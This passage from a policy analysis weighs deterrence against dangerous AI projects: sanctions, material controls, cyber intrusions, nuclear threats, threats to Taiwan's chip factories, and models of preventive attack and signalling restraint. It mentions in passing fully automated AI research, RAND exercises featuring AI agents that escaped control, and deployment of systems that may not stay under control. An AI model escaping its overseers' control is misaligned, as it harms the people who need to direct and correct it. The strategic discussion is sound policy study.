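All of these measures depend on a project needing its people. AI has begun to reduce that need, though laboratories disagree about how much. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. It also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Those estimates used ratings from Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

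Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account in October. It said AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and it had not seen its overall progress speed up significantly. In an interview published the next month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

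The share of the work that AI does is a poor guide to how much a project still depends on people. If AI does a fraction *a* of the research instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the project can go at most 1 / (1 − *a*) times as fast as before. That limit is 1.35 times at 26 percent and ten times at 90 percent. At 90 percent, the tenth of the work left to people takes up all the time, so a company would still slow down if it lost the people who did it. Each of them would be directing far more work than a researcher did in 2024, so losing one could slow the project more than it used to.

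At 100 percent automation, the limit disappears. This is the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja want to deter, and by then threatening researchers would do little to slow the project. Recruiting them or denying them visas could still slow the project before that point, but would be nearly useless in an emergency after it. A commenter on Delaney's review adds that automation would also remove the employees whom foreign spies might recruit, making it harder for outsiders to tell how far the project had got.

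Automating AI research also makes stolen weights more useful to a rival. The weights of an older model contained little of the skill needed to build the next one, so a rival that stole them still needed good researchers. A model that can do the research itself has much of that skill in its weights. Stealing it would be like recruiting a whole laboratory, and how much work the rival could get out of it would depend mainly on how many chips the rival had.

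## Threatening economic value and other assets outside the project

A state can keep spare copies of its model weights and may one day do without most of its researchers, but it can't hide its ports, banks or foreign trade. A rival can threaten these without finding the dangerous project or being able to destroy it. The rival can also choose how much harm to do, since a tariff can be 10 percent or 100 percent, while a missile strike on a data center is hard to scale down.

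Threats against assets outside the project are attractive mainly because they can impose larger losses than sabotage, which can deprive the owner of no more than the project itself. In the earlier calculation, deterring a state from a prize worth 100 required 52.5 of added punishment even when the threat of sabotage was believable, and a state with a large economy could lose far more than that.

Sisson (2022), who favors punishment over denial for deterring an invasion of Taiwan, points out that punishment leaves options open if it fails. Punishment doesn't immediately start a war, and the United States could still decide to fight later. This advantage is smaller with AI, because it may be too late to act once the rival has a superintelligence.

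### Using threats to obtain inspections

Outside assets may also be the only ones a state can sensibly threaten at first. As Abecassis argues in MIRI's essay, if a state needs inspectors to tell it when sabotage is justified, it can't rely on the threat of sabotage to get them admitted. It can instead punish the refusal of inspections, which anyone can see, by restricting something equally visible, such as trade.

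The punishment might not have to be very large. Suppose inspections would do 5 units of harm to the owner of a harmless project, mostly through lost secrets, and 90 to the owner of a dangerous one, because it would have to stop. A sanction that did 20 units of harm would persuade the first owner to admit inspectors but not the second. That sanction would be much too weak to stop the dangerous project, but the threatening state would learn from the refusal which project to investigate.

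This works only if the owners of harmless projects have little reason to refuse inspection. Inspectors from a rival country might learn valuable algorithms or find weaknesses in a laboratory's security, and a government might refuse on principle to give in to blackmail. If secrecy were worth 30 to everyone, both owners would refuse, and the sanction would not help identify the dangerous project.

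The United Nations put similar pressure on Iraq, though Abecassis calls this kind of threat apparently unprecedented. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council kept sanctions in place until inspectors could confirm that Iraq had disarmed. Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons in the early 1990s but obstructed the inspectors for years, partly because Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to think he still had them. In 2003 the United States invaded, citing weapons that no longer existed. A state that refuses inspections may therefore be hiding weakness. Abecassis also warns that anything learned through coercion must be checked carefully, since a government could open one laboratory to inspectors while hiding another.

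### Trade and financial sanctions

*Against racing to AGI* suggests severe economic sanctions as a baseline for enforcing an agreement on AI, but notes that there are few concrete proposals. Political scientists have argued for decades about how often sanctions work.

In the best-known count, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott examined 115 cases of economic sanctions between 1914 and 1990 and judged that 40 had succeeded. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reviewed those 40 and accepted only five. Of the other 35, he concluded that force had directly or indirectly settled 18, that eight showed no evidence that the target had made the concession, that six were not really economic sanctions, and that three were unclear. This reduced the success rate from about 35 percent to about 4 percent.

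Pape thinks sanctions fail because nationalism makes people willing to suffer for what they see as the nation's interests. Modern governments can also find substitutes for lost imports, and rulers can shift the hardship onto opponents and people without power.

Hufbauer, in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, still finds that sanctions succeeded in about a third of a larger set of 224 episodes. He admits that his standard is tolerant, since he counts a success if the sender achieved part of its aim and sanctions contributed substantially. Pape, by contrast, wanted to know what sanctions can do without force. CNAS's *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019) describes an academic consensus that sanctions produce some meaningful change about 40 percent of the time.

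Hufbauer's question is closer to the one that matters for AI, because a state would probably combine sanctions with the threat of sabotage. But his own figures are discouraging for a threat against China:

| Type of episode | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All episodes, 1914–2014 | 34% |
| Friendly relations beforehand | 46% |
| Hostile relations beforehand | 18% |
| Democratic target | 47% |
| Autocratic target | 27% |
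| Major military or policy aims, since 1970 | 28% |
| United States acting alone, since 1970 | 20% |

An American attempt to stop a Chinese AI project would fall into several of the groups where sanctions have the weakest record. A Chinese attempt to stop an American project would target a democracy, but a hostile one with the world's largest economy. Most targets in the data were much smaller than the countries that sanctioned them, so neither case has much precedent.

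Sanctions are also slow. The successful cases in Hufbauer's data took 4.4 years on average. If the compute needed for a given level of AI capability keeps falling sixfold a year, it would fall by a factor of more than 2,600 in that time.

A threat of sanctions can work faster than the sanctions themselves. Hufbauer notes that threats alone persuaded South Korea and Taiwan to stop pursuing nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Counts of imposed sanctions miss many such cases, so they may understate how effective threats can be. But both countries relied on the United States for protection, which gave Washington a kind of leverage it doesn't have over China.

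Increasing sanctions gradually gives a rival a chance to back down at each step, but it may also make the sanctions less likely to work. Hufbauer recommends imposing them at full strength from the start, because gradual pressure gives a government time to rally its people. When sanctions had a major aim, the successful ones cost their targets nearly ten times as much as the failed ones.

Large sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them. In April 2025 the United States raised its new tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 percent, and China answered with 125 percent. In May each side cut its rate by 115 percentage points. Both governments showed that they were willing to start an economic war but not to continue one at that intensity for long. A country that threatens to stop trading until a rival gives up superintelligence would have to be prepared to go without that trade for much longer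 than a month.

Sanctions might be more convincing as a deterrent to sabotage than to a bid for superintelligence, because they would have to outweigh only what a rival gained from one theft or attack. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit in advance to specific responses, such as sanctions, if a foreign state steals model weights or attacks American AI infrastructure. The detailed policy would be mostly secret, and a shorter public statement would be deliberately less specific. If the rival thought it was preventing its own subjugation, though, sanctions would be no more likely to deter its sabotage than to deter a bid for superintelligence.

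### Control of critical materials

China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, and restricting their export has worked better than sanctions usually do. In April 2025 it began requiring licenses to export seven of them and magnets that contain them. Some carmakers soon had to stop production for lack of parts. In October it announced much broader controls, including case-by-case review of exports for making advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses. At the end of that month, China agreed to suspend the October controls for a year. The United States cut some tariffs and agreed to suspend, also for a year, a rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

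This is good evidence that threatening the wider economy can win concessions on technology. But the concession was small and temporary. Washington gave up one rule, which is very different from giving up a project it believed would decide the balance of power.

A threat to withhold materials is believable because the seller would at first lose only some export revenue. But each use weakens the threat, because buyers look for other suppliers. In 2010 Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan slowed sharply after Japan detained a Chinese fishing captain. Japan released him within weeks, then spent years finding other suppliers and reduced China's share of its rare earth imports from about 90 percent to about 60 percent. In July 2025 the US Defense Department bought a stake in the main American rare earth producer and guaranteed it a minimum price. New mines and refineries take years to build,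 so China can still use this leverage, but probably not indefinitely.

### Access to civilian infrastructure

A state can also threaten infrastructure by breaking into its computer systems long before a crisis. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the FBI described intrusions by Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that they attribute to the Chinese state. The group had entered communications, energy, transportation and water networks, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a major crisis or conflict, since the intrusions did not look like ordinary spying.

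China publicly denies responsibility for the intrusions. But the *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had linked them to American support for Taiwan during a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The Americans present took the remarks as an indirect admission and a warning. If they were right, China was using the intrusions at least partly as a deterrent.

Hidden access to a rival's computer systems is hard to use as a threat, because the rival has to know about the access to fear it, and will try to remove it once it knows. A short blackout would prove that the threat was real but also show engineers where to look. Missiles don't have this weakness, since a government can display them without losing them. AI may make the problem worse for the attacker if it helps defenders find intrusions, or ease it if it helps hackers get back in.

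The harm might also be too brief to deter. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of Congress played Washington, while an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. In a crisis over Taiwan, the agent's first attacks disrupted West Coast ports for three to five days. That could matter a great deal to an army trying to reach Taiwan in time, but it would be trivial as punishment for building superintelligence unless the attacker could repeat it for months.

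A longer disruption would endanger hospitals and water supplies, and could lead to war. The government responsible would also find it hard to promise credibly that the disruption would end. Traders can check whether a government has lifted sanctions, but a government cannot easily prove that its hackers have left a power company's network, so a state that gave in would still have to assume that the threat remained.

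### Military and nuclear threats

Some measures, such as a naval blockade, fall between sanctions and nuclear weapons. China imports most of its oil, much of it by sea, and the United States could end a blockade as soon as China complied. But a blockade is an act of war, and the U.S. Navy would have to keep it up for months, risking a fight every time it stopped a ship.

A nuclear threat would outweigh almost anything a country could gain from an AI project, but it would also be very hard to believe, for the same reason Europeans doubted that the United States would sacrifice its own cities for theirs. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, so threatening to use them over an AI project would mean abandoning one of its oldest military policies.

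The closest official precedent is the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review. It said the United States might consider using nuclear weapons in extreme circumstances, which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks." Its examples were attacks on civilians, infrastructure, nuclear forces, and nuclear command or warning systems. The 2022 review dropped these examples but kept a role for nuclear weapons in deterring a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks with strategic consequences.

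This posture covers attacks, and building an AI system isn't an attack. Using AI to disable American nuclear command systems would put China on the wrong side of the 2018 list, but only finishing training a model that might be able to do so would not. Extending the threat to training would require the United States to risk nuclear war over its own estimate of what a model could do.

The posture is more relevant to a state considering an attack on the power grid to punish an American AI project. A blackout severe enough to make Washington give up superintelligence might also count as a strategic attack. The attacker would then risk retaliation much worse than the blackout.

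### Taiwan's chip factories as a hostage

A proposal to destroy Taiwan's chip factories shows in more detail what can go wrong with a countervalue threat. In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) looked for a way to deter China from invading Taiwan without threatening a war between great powers. They thought the Chinese military could probably take the island even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with navy connections told them that the military aimed to take it in 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond.

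Since denial was becoming less believable, McKinney and Harris proposed making a successful invasion ruinous for China. If China invaded, Taiwan would destroy the factories of the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), China's most important chip supplier. In 2020 only 6 percent of the chips used in China came from domestic factories. Taiwan would also fire missiles at chip plants on the mainland, and its engineers would escape abroad. The United States and its allies would impose sanctions, and might let Japan, South Korea and Australia develop nuclear weapons. McKinney and Harris didn't expect any one of these measures to be enough.

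They recognized that China might not believe Taiwan would wreck its own leading industry, so they suggested a mechanism that would destroy the factories automatically once an invasion was confirmed. Their precedent was Sweden, which threatened to ruin its iron mines if Nazi Germany invaded.

A deterrent should be judged by what it adds to the costs the rival already expects, and one criticism of this threat is that it adds too little. Roger Cliff (2022), discussing the proposal in an Army War College podcast, agreed with the Air Force's Eric Chan that the loss of the chip industry would be fairly minor beside the other costs of a war. China's exports to the United States and Japan alone were worth more than $600 billion a year, and a war would probably stop most of that trade anyway. Cliff still thought that any added cost would help somewhat.

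He also doubted that Chinese leaders would judge the matter by material gains and losses. They already had most of the economic benefits of unification, and its remaining value was largely symbolic. A leader who feared being ousted if Taiwan were permanently lost might accept almost any damage to prevent that loss. The same could be true of AI if a government came to see leadership in it as a matter of national pride or survival.

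Another objection, from The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, is that a deterrent should threaten the enemy's assets, whereas this one would destroy Taiwan's. Taiwan would lose much of its economy and the chips it needs for its own missiles. The article prefers an embargo on chips and chipmaking equipment, which would hurt China without destroying anything in Taiwan.

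In 2023, the American congressman Seth Moulton suggested that the United States should warn China it would blow up TSMC. The former defense official Michèle Flournoy replied that this would cost the world economy about $2 trillion in the first year. Taiwan's defense minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said his forces would not tolerate it, Taiwan News reported. Hioe (2023) pointed out that an American attack on the factories would be an act of war against Taiwan. Such a threat is much less credible when the country that would have to permit the attack promises to resist it.

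Destroying TSMC's factories may not be necessary. Taiwan's security chief, Chen Ming-tong, said in 2022 that even if China seized the "golden hen," it wouldn't lay golden eggs. Gizmodo explains that he meant TSMC depends on suppliers around the world. Those suppliers could stop delivering parts and materials, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the most advanced machines could be disabled remotely. China would suffer much of the same loss, and the factories could reopen after a settlement.

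The proposal would be harder still to adapt to AI. An automatic response to an invasion is at least conceivable because an invasion is unmistakable, but an automatic response to a "dangerous" training run could destroy a vital industry over a misreading of a laboratory's progress. Threatening the factories would also serve Washington less well now than in 2021. American companies depend on TSMC's best AI chips, while American export controls now keep Chinese companies from buying most of them, so losing the factories would probably set back American AI more than Chinese AI.

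### Companies build AI, but governments face the threats

The government that suffers a punishment is often not the developer of the AI system. Suppose an AI project is worth 100 to a private company, and a foreign state threatens sanctions that would cost the whole country 200. If the company bears 1 percent of that cost, it loses 2 and still gains 98 by continuing. The threat works only if the government gives in and then makes the company stop. If the government is 70 percent likely to give in, and then 70 percent likely to succeed in stopping the company, the threat has a 49 percent chance of working.

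An American president who wanted to stop a company would need legal authority and might face a long court case. China's ruling party has more control over Chinese companies. China's leaders may therefore find it easier to stop a laboratory in response to an American threat than an American president would in response to a Chinese one, though they may also be less willing to give in.

*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a companion piece to *Superintelligence Strategy*, says that powerful states can deter one another but that nobody can robustly deter nonstate actors. That passage is about terrorists, though, and companies should be much easier to deter because they have property, investors and customers. In a reply to Hufbauer, Eric Lorber describes how the United States made European and Asian companies choose between business with Iran and access to American financial markets. Many left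 Iran, changing their behavior much more readily than the Iranian government did.

One option is to threaten AI companies directly, but China has few ways to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so they have no sales there to lose. Their suppliers and investors are more exposed. The chipmaker Nvidia, for example, has sold billions of dollars' worth of chips in China, and Chinese regulators opened an antitrust investigation of it in December 2024. But a company that expects to own the most valuable technology in history may accept losing one market. Pressure on the company could also persuade its government that the project is worth protecting.

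### When the AI industry becomes the hostage

The AI industry is now so large that threatening it also threatens the rest of the American economy. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year, an average of more than $160 billion each. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. In September, *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (The Free Press, 2026) put American spending on data centers, chips and computing power at roughly $700 billion for the year.

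Share prices magnify this exposure. In late 2025 seven technology companies, most of them investing heavily in AI, made up about a third of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. The index was worth more than $50 trillion, so a 10 percent fall in those seven companies would have erased roughly $1.7 trillion. Many Americans hold these shares in their retirement accounts. An attack on a few data centers might destroy only several billion dollars' worth of equipment and still cost investors hundreds of times as much if they concluded no site was safe.

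Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf were already a punishment of this kind. In *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, Balents (2026) describes them as retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign and as the first deliberate physical attacks on private data centers.

A Chinese attack on American data centers would therefore do more economic damage beyond the AI project than an American attack on Chinese ones. The threat of that damage could make the American government more cautious. But Washington might also see such an attack as an assault on the country's savings and respond as it would to an attack on its banks. The companies' size also gives them political influence, so a president who feared a market crash might hesitate to restrain them even without a foreign threat.

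A threat against share prices is also hard to control. Investors may sell as soon as they hear it, which punishes the owner before it has decided whether to comply. China sells a great deal to American consumers and would suffer from a severe American recession. Taiwan would be even more exposed, because TSMC's market value exceeds the island's annual economic output, according to a former vice premier's conference remarks reported by OCAC News.

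### Making it worthwhile to comply

Governments often struggle to convince a rival that complying will stop the harm or keep it from starting. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored sanctions, even though international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the agreement's limits. A government considering an American offer on AI would have to ask whether the next president would honor it.

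McKinney and Harris paired their threats with a proposal to lower China's "cost of restraint", meaning what it loses by not invading. They wanted Washington to state clearly that it would not support Taiwan's independence, so that China could wait without giving up its goal. In 1975 Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger that China could wait a hundred years for Taiwan. Cliff replied that these reassurances were already American policy, so repeating them would change little.

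Waiting is dangerous in AI if the other side keeps working, and harsher threats don't remove that danger. MIRI suggests studying arrangements that combine threats with credible promises to share the benefits of AI. The threatening state could reassure the other side most directly by accepting the same limits and inspections on its own projects, but it would then give up the lead it might have hoped to protect.

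## Whether threats against AI assets invite an early attack

A government can cut off a rival's trade this year or next year and do much the same harm. An attack on the rival's AI project has a deadline, because it has to come before the project succeeds, and outsiders don't know when that will be. Several critics of MAIM think this uncertainty would lead governments to attack too soon. Taken together, their argument runs like this:

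1. Neither government can reliably tell how far the other's project has got.
2. AI improves gradually, so no single event shows that the project has become intolerable.
3. Once the project succeeds, its owner may be able to block any attack.
4. Each government knows that the other is making the same calculation.

If all of this is true, a government that waits for better evidence may wait too long, so it has a reason to attack early, even on weak evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. But they blame the race to superintelligence for the danger and see MAIM as a way to manage it.

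### What a rival can see

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that intelligence agencies can count chips and watch data centers, but that algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data, which are harder to observe, may matter just as much. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025. It cost much less than American frontier models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

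Arnold adds that progress may come in bursts too quick for spies to follow, and that at least a dozen American laboratories work on frontier models, some at several sites. He thinks Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate, although many publish their models. Delaney expects China to have less trouble tracking technical progress, because American security probably isn't good enough to hide it from Chinese intelligence. But influential people in China are more likely to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might see the progress and not worry about it.

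Poor evidence can lead a state to attack needlessly or to overlook a real threat. In one of Arnold's examples, American officials see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and order sabotage. In the other, they miss a powerful new model design and do nothing.

A government might often be wrong about whether a rival's project is dangerous. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the project has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous in any year, and intelligence agencies raise the alarm over 90 percent of dangerous projects and 10 percent of harmless ones. They then raise a correct alarm in 4.5 percent of years and a false one in 9.5 percent, so only 32 percent of alarms are correct. The government might still attack. If an attack is certain to work but does the government 100 units of harm, and ignoring a dangerous project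 does it 1,000, attacking makes sense whenever the chance of danger is above 10 percent, as it is after an alarm.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any AI race would have this problem, and that MAIM includes measures to reduce it, such as verifying where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centers. In the example, inspections that cut false alarms from 10 percent of harmless projects to 1 percent would make about 83 percent of alarms correct. Hendrycks and Khoja add that governments won't hurry to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that deterrence gives them one.

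They are right that a frightened government might attack whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. But a standing threat of sabotage gives a project's owner a reason to hide its progress, and Arnold expects governments to spread false information to do so. Without inspections, the threat could make the evidence about that progress worse.

### Where the threshold lies

Wildeford and Delaney compare gradual progress to slicing a salami. If the United States moves toward superintelligence in small steps, China has no obvious point at which to object. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the lack of a threshold is one reason intelligence would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war.

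A project that advances in small steps can push a rival government to attack early, though it might seem that the government would attack too late or never. Suppose the project will take 20 steps, each of which harms the rival by 5 units, and attacking would harm the rival by 60. No single step is worth attacking over, but a government that adds up all the steps can prevent 100 units of harm by attacking at the start. After eight steps, only 60 units are left to prevent, and an attack is no longer worthwhile. A government that looks ahead therefore has the most to gain from attacking when the project still looks harmless.

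Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. Laws often use words like "reasonable" and still influence how people behave. They agree that a label like "AGI" would be too vague to help, but think governments could begin with a rough line and clarify it through regular talks. If the talks failed, an early, mild act of sabotage would show the owner that the project had gone too far.

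The comparison with law is weak because both parties to a case usually accept a court's decision about what was reasonable, and no court could settle that question for Washington and Beijing. Sabotage works as a message only if the target's owner recognizes it as sabotage.

The time available to respond is also in dispute. Abecassis argues that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, which would make it useless as a red line. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections superintelligence comes months or years after a recursion starts, and that inspections could help enforce an earlier red line if necessary.

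Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which nobody is sure what rivals can do, so quick and open progress might reduce miscalculation. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it encourages companies to cut corners on safety and security. Both could be right, since a faster race would shorten the uncertain period but leave less time to check an alarm.

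### Whether the winner would be safe from attack

The pressure to attack early depends heavily on whether building superintelligence first would protect the state that did it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear a hair-trigger balance in which governments attack prematurely on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja don't dispute that a state with sole access to superintelligence might dominate everyone else. They argue that states therefore need agreed steps of escalation, which would give an alarmed government milder options than war.

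James Fearon, who wrote for the same collection as Kreps and colleagues, rejects the premise that AGI will make a disarming nuclear strike reliable, because nobody can test such an attack realistically and the defender has many countermeasures. It can use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or find other ways to deliver a bomb. If he is right, a country that loses the AI race can still deter an invasion and has much less reason to attack.

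Karl Mueller accepts that a perfect first strike may be a fantasy but points out that leaders act on what they believe. Brundage warns that a state which thinks its deterrent is about to fail may feel an "imperative to strike first." Fearon's argument therefore reduces the danger only if governments believe it. Rendall and colleagues suggest that many policymakers will instead mistakenly dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That would make preventive war less likely but leave them unprepared for an accident.

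Discussions of MAIM usually assume that the country behind in the race would attack the leader. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out the factors that push states toward preventive attack and applies them to AGI. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

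A country that already has AGI may plausibly be more likely to attack early than one that is behind, because it knows what AGI can do and may have better means of attack, while the country that is behind has to act on a forecast. MAIM offers little protection against an attack by the leader. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that transparency and talks will reduce the risk of preventive war, but a leader with a monopoly would have little reason to accept inspections.

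### What an attacker gains by going first

Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked as soon as it looks close to superintelligence, and so decides to attack first. This resembles Schelling's homeowner and burglar, who may shoot each other although both would prefer to walk away. But a first strike on data centers, unlike one on missile silos, doesn't destroy weapons the enemy would use to retaliate. The enemy can still use its missiles and hackers to wreck the attacker's own data centers the next day.

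In Schelling's model, a country does better to hold back than to attack first as long as the chance that the other side attacks is below 1 − *h*, where *h* is the gain from surprise. If each country can always destroy the other's project in return, surprise gains nothing and *h* is 0. Fear of an attack is then a good enough reason to attack first only if the other side is certain to attack.

A surprise attack regains its advantage if the attacker's AI can block retaliation, if the victim can't tell who attacked, or if only one country has protected its data centers. Arnold's spiral is therefore most dangerous near the end of a race or when one project is more exposed than the other. At other times, the main temptation to attack comes from fear of losing the race.

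### Why a worse catastrophe may not slow the race

David Tan, a finance researcher, models that fear in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two states can each deploy AGI or wait. The first to deploy wins the prize if the system stays under control, and both suffer if it doesn't. The model uses these quantities:

- *V* is the value of the prize.
- *I* is the cost of building and deploying the system.
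- *π* is the chance that the system stays under control.
- *D* is the loss each side suffers if it doesn't.

If the winner takes the whole prize, the choices are worth:

- Deploying first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − *π*)*D*

Suppose *V* is 100, *I* is 10, *π* is 0.8 and *D* is 1,000. Deploying first is worth −130, and letting the rival deploy first is worth −200. Both states would be better off if neither deployed, since each would get 0. But a state that is sure its rival will deploy would rather deploy first, because it would lose 130 instead of 200.

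Making the catastrophe worse doesn't change that choice. If *D* rises to 10,000, deploying first is worth −1,930 and coming second −2,000, so going first is still better by 70 because the expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both cases. Tan calls the range of prizes for which states deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region." With the original numbers it runs from 12.5 to 262.5, and the larger catastrophe raises the upper end to about 2,500. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a side can avoid the catastrophe by waiting.

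The states in Tan's model can't attack each other, but suppose we add a sabotage option that reliably keeps both sides from deploying and leaves the saboteur with a loss of 60, including any retaliation. Both states would choose sabotage, because a loss of 60 is better than a loss of 130 or 200. A state that expected to come second would accept a loss of up to 200 to stop the race.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar result. In its simplest model of the United States and China, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the situation less stable.

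The weak point in Tan's model is its assumption that the rival will deploy anyway, with the same risk of disaster. RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* examines states that can still choose whether to race. According to Tan, it finds that they can cooperate stably if the harm from losing control would exceed the gain from going first. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also let each state's decision affect the danger. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and that a complete pause is safe, so pausing serves each state's own interest if the catastrophe is bad enough.

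Roussel and colleagues also find that the two countries are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. If one is far ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other keeps racing to overtake it. The models therefore differ mainly in whether a government thinks its own restraint would make a disaster less likely. An American president who expected China to build the same system a month later would behave as Tan predicts.

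Tan's results also complicate the case for inspections. Reliable monitoring reduces the pressure to race while both sides are far from success, because each can see that it has time. Near the end, a state might learn from monitoring that its rival is about to win and respond by deploying an unsafe system of its own. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with a promise to share the prize. In the numerical example, eliminating the suicide region would require guaranteeing the loser about 49 percent of the prize. That figure is based on Tan's standard, which also counts the harm each side does to the other.

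### Whether a leader can promise restraint

Instead of sharing its lead, a state could try to convince its rival that it would not abuse that lead. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study this with a series of signaling games, models in which one player tries to show the other what it intends. The United States is about to gain a decisive advantage, and its rival doesn't know whether it is restrained or aggressive. The game has three steps:

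1. The United States does something costly to signal restraint.
2. The rival either attacks or waits.
3. If the rival waited, the United States gains its advantage and decides whether to dominate the rival.

Suppose each side would lose 30 units in a war. The rival would lose 100 if America dominated it. An aggressive America would gain 80 from domination, while a restrained one would gain nothing. The rival should attack if it thinks the chance of domination is above 30 percent.

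America can't prove good intentions in this game by spending money. A restrained American government would pay up to 30 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 110 because it would also gain the chance to dominate. The rival therefore learns nothing from any payment a restrained government would be willing to make.

A penalty that applies only if the United States breaks its promise works better. If the penalty is at least 80, even an aggressive government gains nothing from domination, so the rival doesn't need to know which kind of government it faces. But a large enough penalty is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country that dominated the world might not care about its reputation.

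Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word, so the United States would in effect be choosing to put one of its own assets at risk. But a country with overwhelming power might take the chips back by force, or no longer need them.

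A promise can also fail because a government changes. In the example, the rival should attack despite a convincing signal if it thinks there is more than a 30 percent chance that a restrained America will become aggressive later, and an election could easily create that much doubt.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which the rival has several doubts. Suppose it thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70 percent chance that the United States will get one if it is, and a 70 percent chance that the United States would then use it for domination. The chance of all three is 34 percent, so the rival attacks. Reducing one of those figures to 60 percent lowers the combined chance to 29 percent, and the rival waits. In a close case, then, even modest reassurance might prevent a war. Patell and Guest point out that Hendrycks and Khoja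 say states can't trust their rivals with superintelligence but don't consider whether a state could build that trust.

### What happens in exercises

None of these models can show how real officials would behave. RAND has run crisis exercises in which people have to decide what to do. Girven reports that RAND's Infinite Potential program held 52 sessions in about a year, each using one of nine AGI scenarios. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders spent more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per two-hour session, on crises that included economic disruption, cyberattacks and AI agents that had escaped control.

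The exercises are meant to prepare officials, and Girven says prediction is not the goal. They can show which questions a government would struggle to answer quickly, but not how often a real crisis would lead to an attack. The designers start the exercises with a crisis already under way, and players know that nobody will die if they order a strike. The 52 sessions also share only nine scenarios, so they are less varied than they might appear.

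Abecassis describes two tabletop games that bear more directly on early attack. In each, secret sabotage slowed both projects without stopping them. The games are limited evidence that minor sabotage doesn't have to start a spiral of escalation. They also suggest that after minor sabotage, both governments would still have the fear that made them act, and would have a reason to try something more drastic as the race neared its end.

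### Whether a usable red line exists

A red line reduces the pressure to attack early if each government can tell that the other hasn't crossed it. Hendrycks's preferred line is fully automated AI research. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, expects this process of AI improving AI to take months and to be noticeable to rivals. But a laboratory can hand more of its research to AI without changing its buildings, chips or power use, so a rival would probably need spies or inspectors inside to tell when people had stopped doing the work.

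A limit on what models can do would address the danger more directly than a limit on chips, but it would be harder to check. Patell and Guest explain that a government trying to show it has no threatening AI must convince its rival that its known models lack the dangerous abilities and that it has no hidden powerful models. Methods for checking what known models can do are still at an early stage. Ruling out hidden models might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country to make sure there are no secret data centers.

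Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Kreps and colleagues, doubt that traditional arms control can solve this problem. Military and civilian AI are often the same technology, so checking one exposes the secrets of the other. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military systems recognizable, for example through separate hardware or watermarks that outsiders can verify. This could help a government avoid attacking an ordinary commercial service, but it would help less with a commercial general-purpose model that could also design weapons.

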